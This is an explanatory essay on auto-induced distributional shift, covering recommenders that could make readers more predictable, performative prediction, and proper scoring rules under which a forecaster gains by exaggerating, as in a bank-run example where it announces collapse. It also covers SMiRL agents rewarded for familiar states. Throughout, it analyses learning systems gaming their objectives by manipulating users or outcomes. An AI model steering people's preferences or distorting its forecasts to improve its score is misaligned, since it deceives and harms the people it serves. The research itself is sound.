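# Auto-induced distributional shift: how learning systems gain by making their inputs more predictable

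## How a learner can change its own inputs

Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) is a change in a learning system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. The standard example is a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts which articles readers will click. The score rises if the recommender learns its readers better, but also if the readership becomes easier to predict because erratic readers have left or settled into a habit. A reader who clicks on football nine times in ten is easier to predict than one whose clicks fall evenly on football, politics and cooking, and the score does not depend on how the site came to have so many football fans.

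Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, which focuses on this case. They regard it as a kind of cheating for a news system to improve its score by changing its readers, since this alters the task its designers set. They class it as a specification problem, a gap between the performance metric and what the designers meant by it. The designers wanted the system to become more accurate by predicting better, but the metric rewards accuracy however it is achieved. Designers could in principle penalize every unwanted method, but Krueger and colleagues think this is intractable in real settings. Having people judge the results does not help much either, because a system can get good judgments by making the judges' preferences easier to satisfy.

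### Who arrives, and how they respond

The recommender in this example uses supervised learning. The designers supply examples that each pair an input x (here, the reader) with a correct answer y (the article that reader clicked). Training then adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a number that measures its errors. The theory usually assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), so each is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. For a news site, that means tomorrow's readers come from the same pool as yesterday's and have the same tastes, whatever the site showed them in between.

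Distributional shift is any change in that distribution over time. The joint distribution of readers and clicks splits into two factors,

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x),

and a shift can enter through either.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs, such as a change in who visits a site. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. This self-selection changes the average visitor without changing any individual, and it can look like an improvement on the recommender's metrics. Covariate shift need not involve people. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

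Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), or how a given person responds. Psychologists have found that seeing a fake news story once makes people more inclined to believe it, an instance of the illusory truth effect. Krueger and colleagues infer that people presumably become more interested in such stories too. If so, the same reader clicks differently the next day.

A site's operators cannot always tell from its logs which of these has happened. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) considers a platform on which user activity has changed. If the age mix has also changed, and people of each age behave as they did before, the platform is merely observing more young users. If the age mix has held steady, something else caused the change, possibly something nobody recorded. A site with no data on age could therefore easily mistake an influx of teenagers for a change of taste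 among its regular users. Anyone who claims that a recommender has changed what people want is claiming concept shift, and must first rule out such an influx.

### When the system is the cause

ADS is distributional shift caused by the learner itself. It can be covariate shift or concept shift, since those terms describe what changes, whatever the cause. Krueger and colleagues contrast ADS with a crash predictor trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. The data have shifted, but they would have shifted without the predictor.

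Designers sometimes want ADS. For example, when a collision alarm works, the drivers it warns brake, and the crashes it predicted do not happen. The better the alarm works, the less accurate its forecasts look, but its purpose is to reduce collisions, and the shift serves that purpose. The recommender was meant to predict the interests its readers already had, so a shift in those interests does not serve its purpose. For Krueger and colleagues, then, whether ADS is good or bad depends on whether the change fits the goal behind the metric.

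A medical case from earlier work shows how an accurate model can do harm this way. A model trained on hospital records gave asthmatic patients a lower risk of pneumonia than other patients. The records were right in a sense, because doctors had been treating asthmatics more aggressively. If a hospital relied on the prediction to treat them less aggressively, it would remove the care that had kept their risk low. This shift would be an accident, since it improves no metric and so nothing rewards it. The recommender is more worrying because the shift it causes is rewarded.

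### Rewards now and rewards later

Whether a shift pays depends on when the payoff comes and on whether training counts it. This is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where an agent takes actions, each action can change the state of its surroundings, and the agent receives rewards along the way. Training pushes the agent towards actions that lead to a large total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. Myopic training credits an action only with its immediate reward, and setting γ to 0 is the usual way to get it.

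Suppose that showing a reader a lurid story loses the site one click today, because she would rather have read about football, but gives her a habit that adds half a click to each of her next ten visits. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, those later clicks are worth about 2.9 clicks today, so the learner does better by showing the lurid story. If γ = 0, they are worth nothing and it should show the football story instead. Changing the inputs can only help with inputs that have yet to arrive, so a truly myopic learner has no incentive to do it. Krueger and colleagues add that true myopia is harder to implement than it looks, and their experiments support this.

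In ordinary reinforcement learning, nobody tries to suppress ADS, because agents are meant to change their future inputs. A robot that walks to a door, for example, changes what its camera will receive next. Supervised learning on i.i.d. data rules out ADS by assuming that predictions don't affect the data. Problems arise in cases between these two, typically when a recommender keeps learning from the clicks on its own recommendations. The i.i.d. assumption fails there, even though engineers may still think of it as supervised learning, so there is no longer a guarantee that the recommender can't gain from ADS.

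### Present, hidden, revealed, pursued

A learner won't necessarily learn to cause ADS, even if it would benefit from doing so. Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish several things that people often conflate under the word "incentive."

An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. For the recommender, the incentive to drive some readers away is present if some types of reader are easier to predict than others. The task and the metric create this incentive, whichever learner the engineers choose.

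The incentive is *hidden* from a learner if that learner would not pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. For example, it is hidden from a myopic recommender if nothing in the training signal connects today's recommendation with who visits next week. Researchers similarly hide an incentive when they test models. A model would score better if it had fitted itself to the test questions, so the incentive to do that is always present, but researchers hide it by keeping the questions out of training.

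The incentive is *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behaviour, given enough capacity and training. The same myopic recommender can run inside an outer loop, a slower process that selects or tunes learners by their results. An example is population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. If driving readers away improves later results, population-based training copies the recommenders that happen to do it. The incentive is now revealed to the outer loop, even though the metric is the same and each recommender is still myopic.

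Finally, the incentive is *pursued* if the learner performs the behaviour. A learner may not pursue a revealed incentive, perhaps because it is too hard to predict which recommendations will drive people off, or because changing the interests of the readers who stay improves its performance more.

These distinctions make evidence about deployed systems hard to interpret. If a recommender does not drive readers away, the incentive may be hidden, or it may be revealed to a learner that is still too weak to act on it. In the second case, a larger model or a longer training run could change the behaviour without warning. Nor does it prove that a system is pursuing the incentive if readers leave or change, because this can be a side effect of recommendations it made for other reasons. Krueger and colleagues therefore built test environments so simple that any learner to which the incentive is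 revealed should also pursue it.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" argues that hiding a system's incentive to manipulate readers is a good way to keep it from learning to do so. It warns, however, that engineers may not know the incentive exists, or that only a detail of the training hides it, and may expose the incentive by changing that detail.

### Indifference and preservation

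Krueger and colleagues warn against confusing a recommender whose incentive to change readers' tastes is hidden with one that has an incentive to *preserve* those tastes. When the incentive to change tastes is hidden, training neither rewards nor punishes a change. A recommender with an incentive to preserve tastes does better whenever readers stay the same, which might appeal to someone who worries about recommenders changing people.

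Suppose a reader has a mistaken belief about a medicine, and an article would persuade her that she is wrong. A recommender that is indifferent to whether her preferences change will show her the article if she is likely to click on it. One that gains from keeping her preferences fixed has an incentive to hide the article and, if capable enough, to keep her away from other people's good arguments. Krueger and colleagues think indifference is often the better aim, because people naturally change in response to arguments and evidence, and nobody should want to prevent that.

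An indifferent recommender has no incentive to change its readers, but it may still change them by accident, and the asthma case shows how bad such an accident can be. To protect against accidental change, a designer needs a standard for which changes are acceptable, which is much harder to specify than indifference.

### Where the idea comes from

By Krueger's account, the work began in the spring of 2018. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj, Leike and Shane Legg, first presented it at a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning. That version already had the recommender example, a simple test environment and a proposed remedy. Its abstract did not yet use the term ADS. More importantly, it described an outer loop as creating a hidden incentive to cause shift, whereas under the 2020 definitions the incentive is already present and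 the outer loop reveals it.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) acknowledges earlier work on the phenomenon. In 2018, Shah, Blanchet and Johari had analysed how a system's choices can alter the mix of users who arrive, in order to exploit the effect. In a closely related line of research that developed in parallel, *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave a general mathematical treatment of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. Its examples include recommendations that shape users' preferences.

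Krueger considers ADS a little more general than performative prediction, since it also covers systems that act without predicting anything. His group also asked about the incentive, meaning whether a learner will come to cause shifts because it benefits from them. He thinks researchers on performative prediction have been slow to approach that question. Consistent with his view, Perdomo and colleagues treat the shift mainly as something that retraining has to cope with, and ask when repeated retraining will stabilize. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) likewise puts a stable model first among the field's algorithmic goals.

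### Russell's claim about clicks

The best-known statement of the worry is in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. He discusses the algorithms that select content on social media, which companies typically design to maximize the probability of a click. The solution, he writes, "is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to find what users already like. He argues that predictable users click more of what they are shown and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm learns to modify users' minds. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

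The steps of the argument are not equally strong. The first is sound if "predictable" means that there is something the user reliably clicks on. A user who predictably clicks on nothing is ideal for a system scored on accuracy but worthless to one scored on clicks. A system scored on clicks has an incentive to change users whenever some achievable change in them would bring more clicks.

Russell's claim that people with extreme political views are more predictable in what they click on is an empirical generalization. He allows that there may be articles that die-hard centrists would reliably click on, but finds it hard to imagine what they would be.

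The weakest step in the argument is the inference that an algorithm will learn to do whatever would increase its reward. Russell writes that it learns to modify its environment "like any rational entity". In the terms above, he is claiming that the incentive is both revealed and pursued, which depends on how the company trained the system. If training credits each recommendation only with the click it gets, it ignores any later clicks that result from changing the user. Some companies have gone beyond crediting immediate clicks. Facebook, for example, has experimented with deep reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. This suggests that the system gave at least some weight to later rewards, but it isn't evidence that anyone's preferences changed.

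Even where later clicks count, changing a person's preferences is presumably hard, and the gain could be tiny compared with serving the preferences she already has. A system can also get more clicks later in an innocent way, by introducing her to a channel she had never heard of and turns out to like. This makes her future clicks easier to predict, but it gives her new information and may not change what she wants.

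So the passage gives good reasons to believe the incentive is present, but asserts the rest without support. Krueger and colleagues, who discussed the same mechanism, were more careful about its effects. They claimed only that these incentives can contribute to fake news and filter bubbles, and expressly did not claim that they are entirely or even mostly responsible. Russell later studied the question with Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. According to CITRIS, a University of California research institute, their study examined recommenders that shift users' preferences and proposed a way for companies to choose algorithms that keep those preferences closer to how they would have developed naturally.

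## Why a predictor scores better in a more predictable world

A forecaster's accuracy depends partly on skill and partly on how hard the events are to forecast. A weather forecaster in a desert will be more accurate than an equally skilled one on a stormy coast. This does no harm as long as the forecasts don't affect the events, because everyone who forecasts the same events faces the same difficulty. But a news recommender that can change its readers can improve its accuracy by making them easier to predict. Two bodies of theory describe this gain precisely. One is the study of performative prediction in machine learning, and the other is the older theory of scoring rules, which concerns how to pay people for probability forecasts.

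### The distribution map and performative risk

Perdomo and colleagues describe a model's influence on its data with a distribution map D. For each setting θ of the parameters that training adjusts, D(θ) is the distribution the data would come from if someone deployed the model with those parameters. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ. The map doesn't specify how the model changes the data, so it covers readers who change their tastes as well as readers who leave. In the map's basic form, deploying the same model again always yields the same distribution, so a habit that builds up over months fits only if D(θ) describes readers after the habit has settled.

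The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = E over z from D(θ) of ℓ(θ; z).

Here z is a data point, such as a reader and her click, and ℓ(θ; z) is the model's loss on it. The parameters θ appear in both the loss and the data distribution, so changing them can lower the risk through either. The performative optimum, θ_PO, is the model with the lowest performative risk. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss on the data distribution it produces, with that distribution held fixed.

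Suppose a news site forecasts the probability that a certain reader will click on the football story, and its loss is the squared error. She currently clicks half the time, and a forecast of 0.5 leaves her behaviour unchanged. That is the best forecast for her current behaviour, with an average loss of 0.25. Now suppose a forecast of 0.9 causes the site to put football at the top of her page, and she gets into the habit of clicking nine times in ten. The forecast of 0.9 is then accurate, with an average loss of only 0.09. Both forecasts are performatively stable, since each is the best one for the behaviour it produces. But 0.9 has a much lower performative risk, and the data collected under the forecast of 0.5 would not reveal this.

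### Learning and steering

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate the two routes to a low risk. Write R(φ, θ) for the average loss of model θ on the data that an earlier model φ brought about. Then

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

This is true by definition, since R(θ, θ) equals PR(θ). The learning term, R(φ, θ), measures how well the new model fits the existing data. The steering term, in brackets, measures how much the loss changes because the new model changes the data.

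For the football reader, a forecast of 0.9 is off by 0.1 on half of the existing data and by 0.9 on the other half, so its learning term is 0.41. Its steering term is −0.32, so its performative risk is 0.09. A forecast of 0.5 has a learning term of 0.25 and no steering term, so its performative risk is 0.25. An engineer who compared the two on last month's clicks would choose 0.5, although 0.9 does better once deployed.

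Hardt and colleagues use *ex-ante* optimization to mean minimizing the loss on past data, as ordinary supervised learning does, and write θ_SL for the resulting model. *Ex-post* optimization minimizes the performative risk, so it accounts for the data that each candidate model would cause. A company can do this with an explicit model of the distribution map, or with randomized experiments such as A/B tests, which try two versions on separate groups of users. The ex-post solution can't have a higher performative risk than the ex-ante one, because the company could always choose θ_SL.

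An outer loop that selects among trained systems can add ex-post optimization to ex-ante training. If engineers train every version of a recommender on past clicks but keep whichever did best after launch, their choice favours versions that change readers in ways that improve the results. The strength of this effect depends on the length of the test, since a one-day trial only detects changes in readers that happen within a day.

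### Performative power

Steering requires influence. Hardt and colleagues measure a firm's influence by its *performative power*,

P = the largest value, over the actions f open to the firm, of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is user u's current data, z_f(u) is what her data would be if the firm took action f, and dist is a distance measure that the investigator chooses. If z is the time someone spends per week on one genre of video, and the most effective change to the recommender would alter that time by an average of 40 minutes per viewer, then P is 40 minutes. Since P is a maximum, the measured effect of any single action is a lower bound on it, and researchers have used this to study real platforms.

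Proposition 1 of *Performative Power* limits what a firm can gain from steering:

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4 · L_z · P.

L_z is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in a data point. No model available to the firm moves the average user's data by more than P from where they are now, so the datasets that any two models bring about differ by at most 2P. A model's average loss therefore differs by at most 2L_zP between two such datasets. The factor of 4 appears because the proof uses this bound twice, once to compare θ_SL's loss on the past data with its loss on the data it causes, and once to do the same for θ_PO. On the past data, θ_SL does at least as well as θ_PO because it was trained to minimize loss on that data.

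Suppose the site can raise the click rate of 5% of its readers by 40 percentage points, as it did with the football reader, and can't affect the rest. If distance is the change in whether a reader clicks, P is 0.02. L_z is 1 for squared error on a yes-or-no outcome, so the gain from steering is at most 0.08. If the readers it can affect all start out clicking half the time, the actual gain is 5% of 0.16, or 0.008, a tenth of the limit. A low P therefore rules out a large gain from steering, but a high P doesn't imply one, because people may be easy to move and no easier to predict afterwards.

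Hardt and colleagues compare a firm without performative power to a price taker, a seller too small to affect the market price. They then use a model called strategic classification to study what gives a firm this power. In the model, a firm accepts or rejects people based on their features, and people change their features if acceptance is worth the effort. A video maker, for instance, may lengthen her videos because the ranking favours long ones. She won't put in more effort than the service's advantage over her best alternative is worth. This advantage, Δγ, limits even a monopolist's performative power, P: P ≤ 2LΔγ, where L converts effort into distance. If the alternative is just as good, P is zero.

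Personalization increases P. A single cutoff for everyone mostly moves the people just below it, since people above it don't need to change and people far below it give up. If the firm can set a separate rule for each person, it can move each one as far as they are willing to go. P then reaches the highest value the model allows, which also raises the limit in Proposition 1.

Competition can reduce a firm's performative power. When two firms offer perfect substitutes and people always take the better offer, each firm's performative power at a symmetric equilibrium is zero, counting only the rules on which it doesn't lose money. When many firms share the users at random, each has little power, and the equilibrium approaches a performatively stable point. The firms' models still shape the users in that case, but no single firm gains by steering them. If all the firms colluded, together they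 would have a monopolist's power.

The model's result of zero depends on people switching for the slightest advantage, and few readers with ten years of history on one site would do so. The people in the model also know the firm's rule and consider whether responding to it is worthwhile, whereas someone who gradually forms a habit does neither. Competition plausibly weakens the incentive to steer and personalization plausibly strengthens it, but I don't expect competition between two platforms to remove it.

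### Why certainty pays

A scoring rule S(p, i) is the score a forecaster receives if she announced probabilities p and outcome i occurs. Write S(p, q) for her expected score when the true probabilities are q. The rule is *proper* if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for all p and q, so that she cannot raise her expected score by announcing anything other than the true probabilities. It is *strictly proper* if every other announcement lowers her expected score. Two strictly proper rules are widely used. The logarithmic score is log pᵢ, the logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. Its negative is the loss that developers minimize when they train large language models. The quadratic score is 2pᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ², where j runs over all possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no event, it ranks forecasts in the same order as squared error does.

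Let G(p) = S(p, p), the expected score of an honest forecast when the true probabilities are p. Gneiting and Raftery proved in 2007 that a rule is proper exactly when G is convex and

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p) · (q − p),

where g(p) is the slope of G at p. With two outcomes this is easy to picture. G is a curve shaped like a valley, drawn over the line from probability 0 to probability 1. To announce p is to choose the tangent that touches the curve at p, and the expected score is the height of that tangent above the true probability q. A convex curve never runs below its tangents, so the best available score at q is on the curve itself, and the forecaster gets it by announcing q.

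The valley shape of G, an honest forecaster's expected score, makes honesty the best strategy, but it also gives some honest forecasts higher expected scores than others. For the log score, G(p) = Σ p log p, which is minus the entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, so an honest forecaster's expected score rises exactly as the entropy of the outcome falls. For the quadratic score, G(p) = Σp², which for two outcomes is 0.5 at even odds and 1 at certainty. The forecaster can't take advantage of this when q, the true probability distribution, is fixed. If her forecast affects q, she can raise her expected score by making the outcome more predictable.

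Some algebra brings out the two ways to score well. The quadratic score can be rewritten as

S(p, q) = Σq² − Σ(p − q)².

Σq² measures how predictable the world is, and Σ(p − q)² is a penalty for error. When the outcome probabilities q depend on the forecast p, a forecaster can score better by accepting a small penalty to get a more predictable world.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast could not be accurate, because it would change what people did. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered in 1954, as did Herbert Simon the same year, that an accurate public forecast exists whenever the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. In Simon's argument, f(p) is the outcome after a forecast of p is announced. If f is drawn as an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right, it must meet the diagonal somewhere,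 and at that point f(p) = p. Such a forecast is a *fixed point*, meaning that it is accurate once its own effect on the outcome is counted.

There may be several fixed points, and then the forecaster has a choice. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers take account of the forecast when they decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces a probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

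f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Between them, readers exaggerate the forecast or play it down. An announcement of 30% leads to a run with probability 24.6%, and one of 80% with probability 82.1%. Putting some announcements into the formula gives these expected quadratic scores:

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Predictability, Σq² | Penalty for error | Expected score |
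|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.851 | 0.013 | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.849 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% earn the same score, although the bank will probably survive in one case and fail in the other. This is because the quadratic score depends on how certain the outcome is, not on which outcome it is. The honest forecast of 60% scores much worse. More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point that lies between other fixed points never has the highest score among them. Which of the extremes scores higher depends on the rule, because G need not be lowest at even odds.

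The forecaster scores highest by announcing that a run is certain. This is slightly inaccurate, since the probability of a run after the announcement is only 94.6%, but the penalty of 0.006 is small compared with the gain from predictability. Among announcements that leave a run unlikely, the best is about 3%, which scores 0.844. A newspaper system that maximized its expected score would therefore announce the bank's collapse and largely cause it.

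The predictor is not rewarded for the collapse itself. If the middle fixed point were at 0.4 instead of 0.6, the best announcement would be that the bank is certainly safe. The harm comes from a detail of how depositors react, which nobody at the newspaper may have examined.

The log score gives the forecaster the same incentive, though the numbers differ. Its penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite, so the forecaster never announces 100% here. The best announcement is about 97%, after which the probability of a run is about 94%.

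### How inaccurate the best forecast is

The best announcement is inaccurate for a reason that isn't specific to this example. At a fixed point, a small exaggeration adds very little penalty, because the penalty is the square of the error. But it also changes the probability of the outcome, and predictability changes in proportion to that shift. If the newspaper announces 91% instead of 90%, the chance of a run rises to 90.6%. The penalty is about 0.00003 and the gain in predictability is about 0.01, more than three hundred times as much.

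The same reasoning applies at every fixed point except those where a small change in the forecast has no effect on the outcome and those at the minimum of G, where its slope is zero. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no optimal forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is a fixed point. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% can be exceptions. If a 100% forecast of a run made the run certain, that forecast would be both accurate and optimal.

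They also limit the size of the error. For an optimal forecast p,

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L_f · L_G / γ,

where L_f is the fastest rate at which the outcome probabilities respond to the forecast, L_G is the steepest slope of G and γ is its smallest curvature. For the quadratic score and two outcomes, this means that the announced probability is off by at most L_f/2. If each percentage point in the forecast moves the outcome by a fifth of a point, the error can reach 10 points.

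Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, derives the optimal forecast for a simple case. An event has probability p if nobody publishes anything, and a published forecast draws the probability a fraction s of the way towards itself. Under the quadratic score, for s below one half, the best forecast is

p + s(2p − 1) / (2 − 4s),

cut off at 0 and 1. For p = 0.7 and s = 0.2, the forecaster should announce 76.7%, and the event will then have a probability of 71.3%. With s = 0.4 she should announce 100%. Only at even odds is there no reason to exaggerate.

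Chan's model also includes audits, which punish the forecaster more the further her announcement is from p. Heavier punishment brings the best forecast closer to p, but no finite punishment makes it equal p unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1. Both the punishment and the penalty for error are negligible for small deviations.

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated the size of errors under the quadratic score. With two outcomes and a probability that responds linearly to the forecast, the worst error equals the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5. At steeper slopes it shrinks, because nearly any forecast then moves the probability close to the forecast value. With five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear responses and got results for 948. The average error was 0.100, roughly equivalent to shifting seven percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the errors exceeded 0.138. They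 conclude that errors of more than 5 to 10% are common in their setting.

Forecasts in these simulations strongly influence outcomes. The reported averages imply that, in the direction of greatest response, the outcome typically moved more than half as much as the forecast. Few real forecasts have that much influence, so the simulations are better evidence about what the error depends on than about its usual size. The error correlated somewhat more with the fixed point's distance from even odds (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31).

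### Two outcomes and more

With two outcomes, a designer can in principle choose a proper scoring rule that makes the best forecast as close to accurate as they want, for any given limit on the forecaster's influence. This is possible because the error depends on the slope of G relative to its curvature, and an exponential curve can make this ratio as small as one likes.

Under such a rule, accuracy may be worth millions of dollars when the probability is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near one half. A model trained with such a rule could be much worse at forecasting even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that achieves this accuracy has the same defect, and that the defect grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The rule also lets the forecaster choose between fixed points. In the bank example, she would announce a probability close to 10% or 90%,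 whichever the rule happened to reward more.

With three or more outcomes, no proper rule works. For any given strength of influence, there is an error that the designer cannot rule out, and when the influence is weak, this error is at least proportional to its strength. This is because the forecaster has more directions in which to lie. With two outcomes, she can only move the announced probability up or down, and the rule can penalize both heavily. With three, G is shaped like a bowl, and she can shift her announcement sideways along a contour where G stays level. The proof constructs a world in which such a lie pushes the actual outcome up the side of the bowl, so she gains more from the outcome than she loses by lying.

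Changing the way the forecaster optimizes is another option, since some training procedures settle on fixed points without choosing between them.

### When forecasts defeat themselves

The forecasts discussed so far make the predicted outcome more likely, but many do the opposite. For example, drivers who hear that a road is clear will fill it. Chan models an election in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home, so extreme forecasts push the probability back towards 50%. The best forecast is then less extreme than the original probability, which looks like an exception to the pull toward certainty.

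A less confident forecast can still make the outcome more predictable. In Chan's model, a candidate who would win with probability 90% if nobody published a forecast has an accurate public forecast of about 78%. The best forecast under the quadratic score is about 70%, because this lower figure keeps supporters voting and the candidate then wins with probability 83%. The pollster understates the favourite's chances to make the result more certain. Anyone checking for manipulation by looking for overconfident forecasts would find an underconfident one here.

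### Where the argument fails

The argument matters little when the predictor has little influence on the outcome. In Proposition 1, the gain from steering shrinks in proportion to P, and under the quadratic score, the forecast's error shrinks in proportion to L_f. For example, if changing a yes-or-no forecast by one percentage point changes the probability of the outcome by only a fiftieth of a point, the best forecast is off by at most one point.

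A forecaster also can't use its influence without knowing how that influence works. Oesterheld and colleagues assume an expert who knows f, but a company usually has only its logs, which may not be enough to work out f. If a site has always shown the football story to exactly those readers whose history suggests that they like football, nobody can tell from the logs whether they clicked because they like football or because the story was there. Mendler-Dünner and others showed in 2022 that when earlier predictions were a continuous function of people's features, with no randomness, the data in general don't identify the effect of the predictions, but that randomizing the predictions makes the effect identifiable.

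The alternative is to deploy one model after another and measure the results. This is slow because the performative risk can have many local minima even when the ordinary loss has just one. In 2022, Jagadeesan and others devised a search method whose total excess loss over T deployments grows at most roughly as T^((d+1)/(d+2)), where d can be as large as the number of parameters. For d = 8 the bound is T^0.9, which is close to the linear growth of a method that never improves. The exponent moves closer to 1 as d increases, and modern models have millions of parameters.

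This protection may not last. A company that runs A/B tests is constantly randomizing, so it collects the kind of data that can reveal its influence. It may not need a very accurate model of that influence either. Lin and Zrnic showed in 2024 that when data are scarce, a somewhat wrong model of the distribution map can lead to better results than searching without a model.

Finally, the objective may not reward accuracy. Russell, for example, discusses systems scored on clicks. Hardt and colleagues note that the distinction between learning and steering applies to any objective, but the pull toward predictability does not apply to all of them. If an erratic feed kept people watching longest, a company that earns money from viewing time would gain from less predictable viewers.

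An objective can also remove the reward for influence altogether. Chan suggests paying the forecaster a sum that doesn't depend on the outcome, minus the expected penalty for failing an audit. The forecaster can then earn more only by announcing p. But the auditor needs some independent estimate of p, and Chan says it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm in this way.

### Data that also shift for outside reasons

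The theory up to this point attributes every change in the data to the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add changes from outside, such as seasons, new policies or the behaviour of other firms. At time t the data come from the mixture

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) · D(θ) + α_t · P_t,

where P_t is a distribution that the model can't affect and α_t, between 0 and 1, is its share. With α_t = 0 this is ordinary performative prediction. With α_t = 1 the model has no influence, and only the outside world moves the data.

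The formula implies that a firm can gain less by steering when the outside share is large. The choice of model can affect only the remaining share of the data, 1 − α_t, so the most a firm can gain by steering shrinks in proportion to that share. If nine tenths of what readers do depends on the news itself, a recommender can influence only the remaining tenth.

Outside change also moves both targets, the performatively stable model and the performative optimum, over time, so no single model stays best. Lee and Zrnic therefore measure *regret*, the total excess loss of the deployed models compared with the moving target. They show that a company that keeps retraining on its latest data stays close to the stable models, as long as the stable models move slowly and the model's own influence isn't too strong. The outside share relaxes the second condition because it weakens the model's effect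 on its data.

They tested this on real credit records of 30,000 people, with a simulated response in which applicants adjust some of their features to improve their scores. When the outside distribution jumped at random in every round, regret was lower if its share faded quickly. When the outside distribution stayed fixed, a large outside share gave the lowest regret. Because the applicants' reactions were simulated, the experiment confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how strong such reactions are.

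Following the performative optimum is harder, since a company must find out how each change in its model would change the data. Lee and Zrnic analyse what is in effect a continual A/B test, which splits the population in half, deploys a slightly different model to each half and moves towards the one with the lower loss. Both halves face the same outside conditions, so the comparison isolates the models' own effects. When the performative risk is convex and the optimum moves little enough in total, the average regret per round falls towards zero. A large outside share makes convexity easier to satisfy, but if the outside world changes fast, the optimum may move before the method reaches it.

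## Agents rewarded for familiar surroundings

If a recommender makes its readers more predictable, it does so as a by-product of training for accuracy. Some researchers have built agents that are rewarded directly for predictable inputs. The incentive is explicit in these agents' reward, so their behaviour shows what a learner may do when it acts on that incentive.

The best-known method is surprise-minimizing reinforcement learning (*SMiRL*), from Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019). The idea comes from biology. Living things survive by keeping their conditions within a narrow range. For example, people build houses partly to keep out the weather. Berseth and colleagues asked whether an agent would learn useful skills if familiarity were its only reward.

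### How the reward works

Training runs in episodes, such as games of Tetris. Each step of an episode goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the current state and chooses an action, which leads to a new state s.
2. The agent receives the reward log p(s), where p is a probability distribution fitted to the states seen so far in the episode. The negative of this number is the *surprise*.
3. The method adds s to the record and refits p.
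4. The agent's next input contains the new state, the parameters of p and the number of steps so far.

The Tetris board in these experiments is 4 cells wide and 10 high, and p consists of one number per cell, the share of past frames in which that cell was full. Suppose a cell has been full in a tenth of them. If it is empty in the next frame, it adds log 0.9, or −0.11, to the reward. If it is full, it adds log 0.1, or −2.30. The reward therefore falls when blocks pile up in cells that are usually empty, and clearing rows prevents this.

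For simulated robots, p is a bell curve for each joint and speed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Leaving out a constant, the reward is

−Σ [log σ + (s − μ)² / 2σ²].

The first term is higher when the robot's posture has varied little during the episode, so a robot that has been standing still gets more reward for standing still at the next step than one that has been flailing. The second term penalizes a posture that is unusual for that episode.

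The agent needs the parameters of p because its reward depends on history. Otherwise, the same board could earn different rewards in two games, and the agent couldn't see why. The parameters also let the agent learn how its current actions affect what will count as familiar later.

In basic SMiRL, a fixed rule refits the state model p, so the agent can gain only by changing the states it meets. A recommender can also gain by learning to predict better.

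### What the agents learned

Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with two methods that reward novelty, ICM and RND, and with an oracle trained on the task's own reward. In Tetris, after 3,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played without dying and matched the oracle. The agents rewarded for novelty got worse with training because they made increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the SMiRL agent learned to dodge fireballs, which would otherwise have filled its view with explosions. A two-legged SMiRL robot sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground and stop at the edge. Another learned to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it, whereas the robots rewarded for novelty jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal.

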